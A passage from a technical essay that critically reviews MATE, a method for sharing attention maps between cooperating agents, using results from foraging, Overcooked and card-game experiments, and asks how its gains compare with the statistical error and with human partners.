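Benintendi and colleagues also tested MATE in Level-Based Foraging, with two agents collecting apples on a 12-by-12 grid. There were eight apples, and each counted only if both agents picked it up together. A game had only 50 steps, so a pair that headed for different apples lost much of its time.

MATE scored 0.460 ± 0.002 in self-play and 0.446 ± 0.003 in cross-play, compared with 0.356 ± 0.057 and 0.229 ± 0.068 for standard training. Other-play narrowed the gap between the two scores but lowered the self-play score. High-entropy training improved both scores, but less than MATE did.

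MATE's advantage of 0.217 with strangers is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But nearly half of it, 0.104, also appears when agents play with the partners they trained with, so that part is not specific to strangers. The large errors for standard training suggest that some of its runs learned the game badly. MATE's agents may have learned more reliably partly because the object loss pointed them towards apples, which agents trained with the other methods had to discover for themselves. Training agents with the object loss but without the partner's map would test this, but Benintendi and colleagues removed parts of MATE only in the card game.

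The third game was a kitchen from OvercookedV2, the version of Overcooked that Gessler and colleagues designed to require real coordination. Only one cook can see the recipe, and the other has to infer it from the ingredients the first carries and puts in the pot.

| Training | Cross-play score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 104.2 ± 17.8 |
| Other-play | 116.8 ± 10.9 |
| High-entropy training | 125.3 ± 14.4 |
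| MATE | 132.2 ± 3.0 |

MATE's lead of 6.9 points over high-entropy training is well within the error on high-entropy training's score, so the experiment doesn't show that MATE is better. Its lead over other-play is also uncertain, because the difference is 15.4 points with a combined error of about 11.3, and researchers usually want a difference to be about twice its error. Each method had only 12 training runs, which makes six separate pairs of strangers. The comparison favored high-entropy training in one respect, because Benintendi and colleagues reported the setting that did best in cross-play. MATE's results were much more consistent, though, which would be valuable in itself if it persists with more runs.

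MATE's consistency with strangers came with a lower score in self-play, 143.3 compared with 167.6 for standard training and 208.6 for the best high-entropy setting. A designer who controls both cooks would do better with either of the other two methods.

Changing what the agents saw improved scores much more. Gessler and colleagues had reported an average of 47 for other-play with strangers in this kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues got 116.8 from the same method after centring each agent's view on itself, which stopped agents from forming habits tied to fixed places in the kitchen. That gain of about 70 points is more than four times what MATE then added. Gessler and colleagues had also reached 112 by training agents from more varied starting situations. So most of the trouble with strangers in this kitchen had little to do with whether the agents shared attention.

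The kitchen also gave MATE little information to use. An agent received its partner's attention only for the squares it could see itself, so that the map wouldn't reveal the recipe. The two fields of view overlapped in about 262 of 400 steps, and the shared part averaged 11 of the 50 squares in each view. In one episode that Benintendi and colleagues describe, the informed cook came back to the pot with an ingredient that revealed the recipe. The other cook's attention moved to it, and that cook learned from this that the finished soup was the right one to deliver. This is how one would hope the method works, but it is a single episode.

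### Is it joint attention or a message?

The obvious objection to MATE is that it gives agents a private communication channel. People have to judge each other's attention from eyes and hands, but MATE's agents receive a complete, exact attention map at every step, already translated into their own view of the scene. The agents in the other groups receive nothing similar. This decides the card game comparison in advance, since no method can beat 20% with strangers unless information passes between them.

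A fairer comparison would let the other agents see where their partner is pointing. The game already has seven steps of pointing, and the program could translate a pointed-at card between views as easily as it translates a map. If agents trained with other-play and visible pointing also matched 82% of the time, attention maps would be one of several signals that work. I expect pointing would do quite well with a suitable training signal, because it identifies a card without any agreed code.

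The version without the object loss partly answers the objection. Its agents had the same private channel and still matched only by chance, so the channel alone wasn't enough. But the object loss both ties attention to objects and rewards each agent for following its partner. Benintendi and colleagues stress the tie to objects, though the reward for following may explain most of the effect. One could test this by keeping that reward but comparing the raw maps square by square, without an object detector. This might work nearly as well in the card game, where the cards take up most of what there is to attend to, but the detector would probably matter more in a cluttered kitchen.

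An attention map differs from most messages that agents learn to send. When two agents invent a code, the meaning of each symbol depends on their shared history, and an agent without that history can't decode it, just as GPT-5.2 couldn't tell what Gemini meant by a light. A weight on the green card, like a finger pointing at it, refers to that card whichever agent produced it. The map is still communication about objects, but that doesn't rule out joint attention, which some accounts treat as partly communication.

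MATE's agents come closer to meeting the other requirement, awareness of the shared focus, than the 2021 agents, which never received each other's maps. When Ann and Ben converge on purple, each has information, one step old, that the other is attending to purple. Neither has information on whether its own map has reached the other. The maps always arrive, so training may have taught the agents to act as if they will, but the agents have never faced a case where doing so made a difference.

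One could create such cases by sometimes blocking one agent's map and telling both agents when this happens. If Ben can't receive Ann's map, Ann should go to his card and Ben should stay where he is. If both maps arrive, the agents need a rule for who gives way. Agents that learned to behave differently in the two situations would be using information about what their partner knows. The experiment would also show whether the card game requires each agent to receive the other's map. It may not, because a pair in which one agent always follows and the other always stays put would match every time. Ann and Ben's stag hunt would be a harder test, since one-sided awareness isn't enough there.

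### How strange the strangers are

The agents in these experiments had never met, but they ran the same program with the same settings and differed only in the random numbers used in training. This is acceptable by the usual standard, because Hu and colleagues defined zero-shot coordination as a problem for designers who can agree beforehand on a training method but not on the behaviour it produces. Even so, two companies that implement the same method will make different choices about details.

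In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether details of the training program matter for other-play. They trained agents to play the cooperative game Yokai using 22 versions of the program that differed in network type, learning schedule and other settings. They kept the 11 versions whose agents played well with their training partners. Agents that had not trained together averaged 4.89 points when they came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions, a negligible difference.

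This is encouraging for other-play, but MATE requires more of a partner. The partner must produce an attention map of the same scene in a form that the agent can translate, and training must have made the map's weights follow relevant objects. An agent trained by another method may have no such map, or may put large weights on places unrelated to its next action. The networks with an attention schema in the experiment by Farrell and colleagues likewise learned to recognise mainly attention that worked like their own.

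People differ from MATE's agents even more. An eye tracker could show where a person is looking, but only as one slightly inaccurate point at a time. The person would also need to see what the agent is attending to, perhaps as a highlight on the object. Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial partners and left open whether people could use the signal.

Results from Hanabi suggest caution in assuming that agents that coordinate well with artificial strangers will do as well with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second, so training for artificial strangers does seem to have helped with human ones. But the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with artificial strangers that differed from it only in their random numbers,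 the same kind of stranger that MATE's agents faced. Its average score fell by more than half when its partner was a person.
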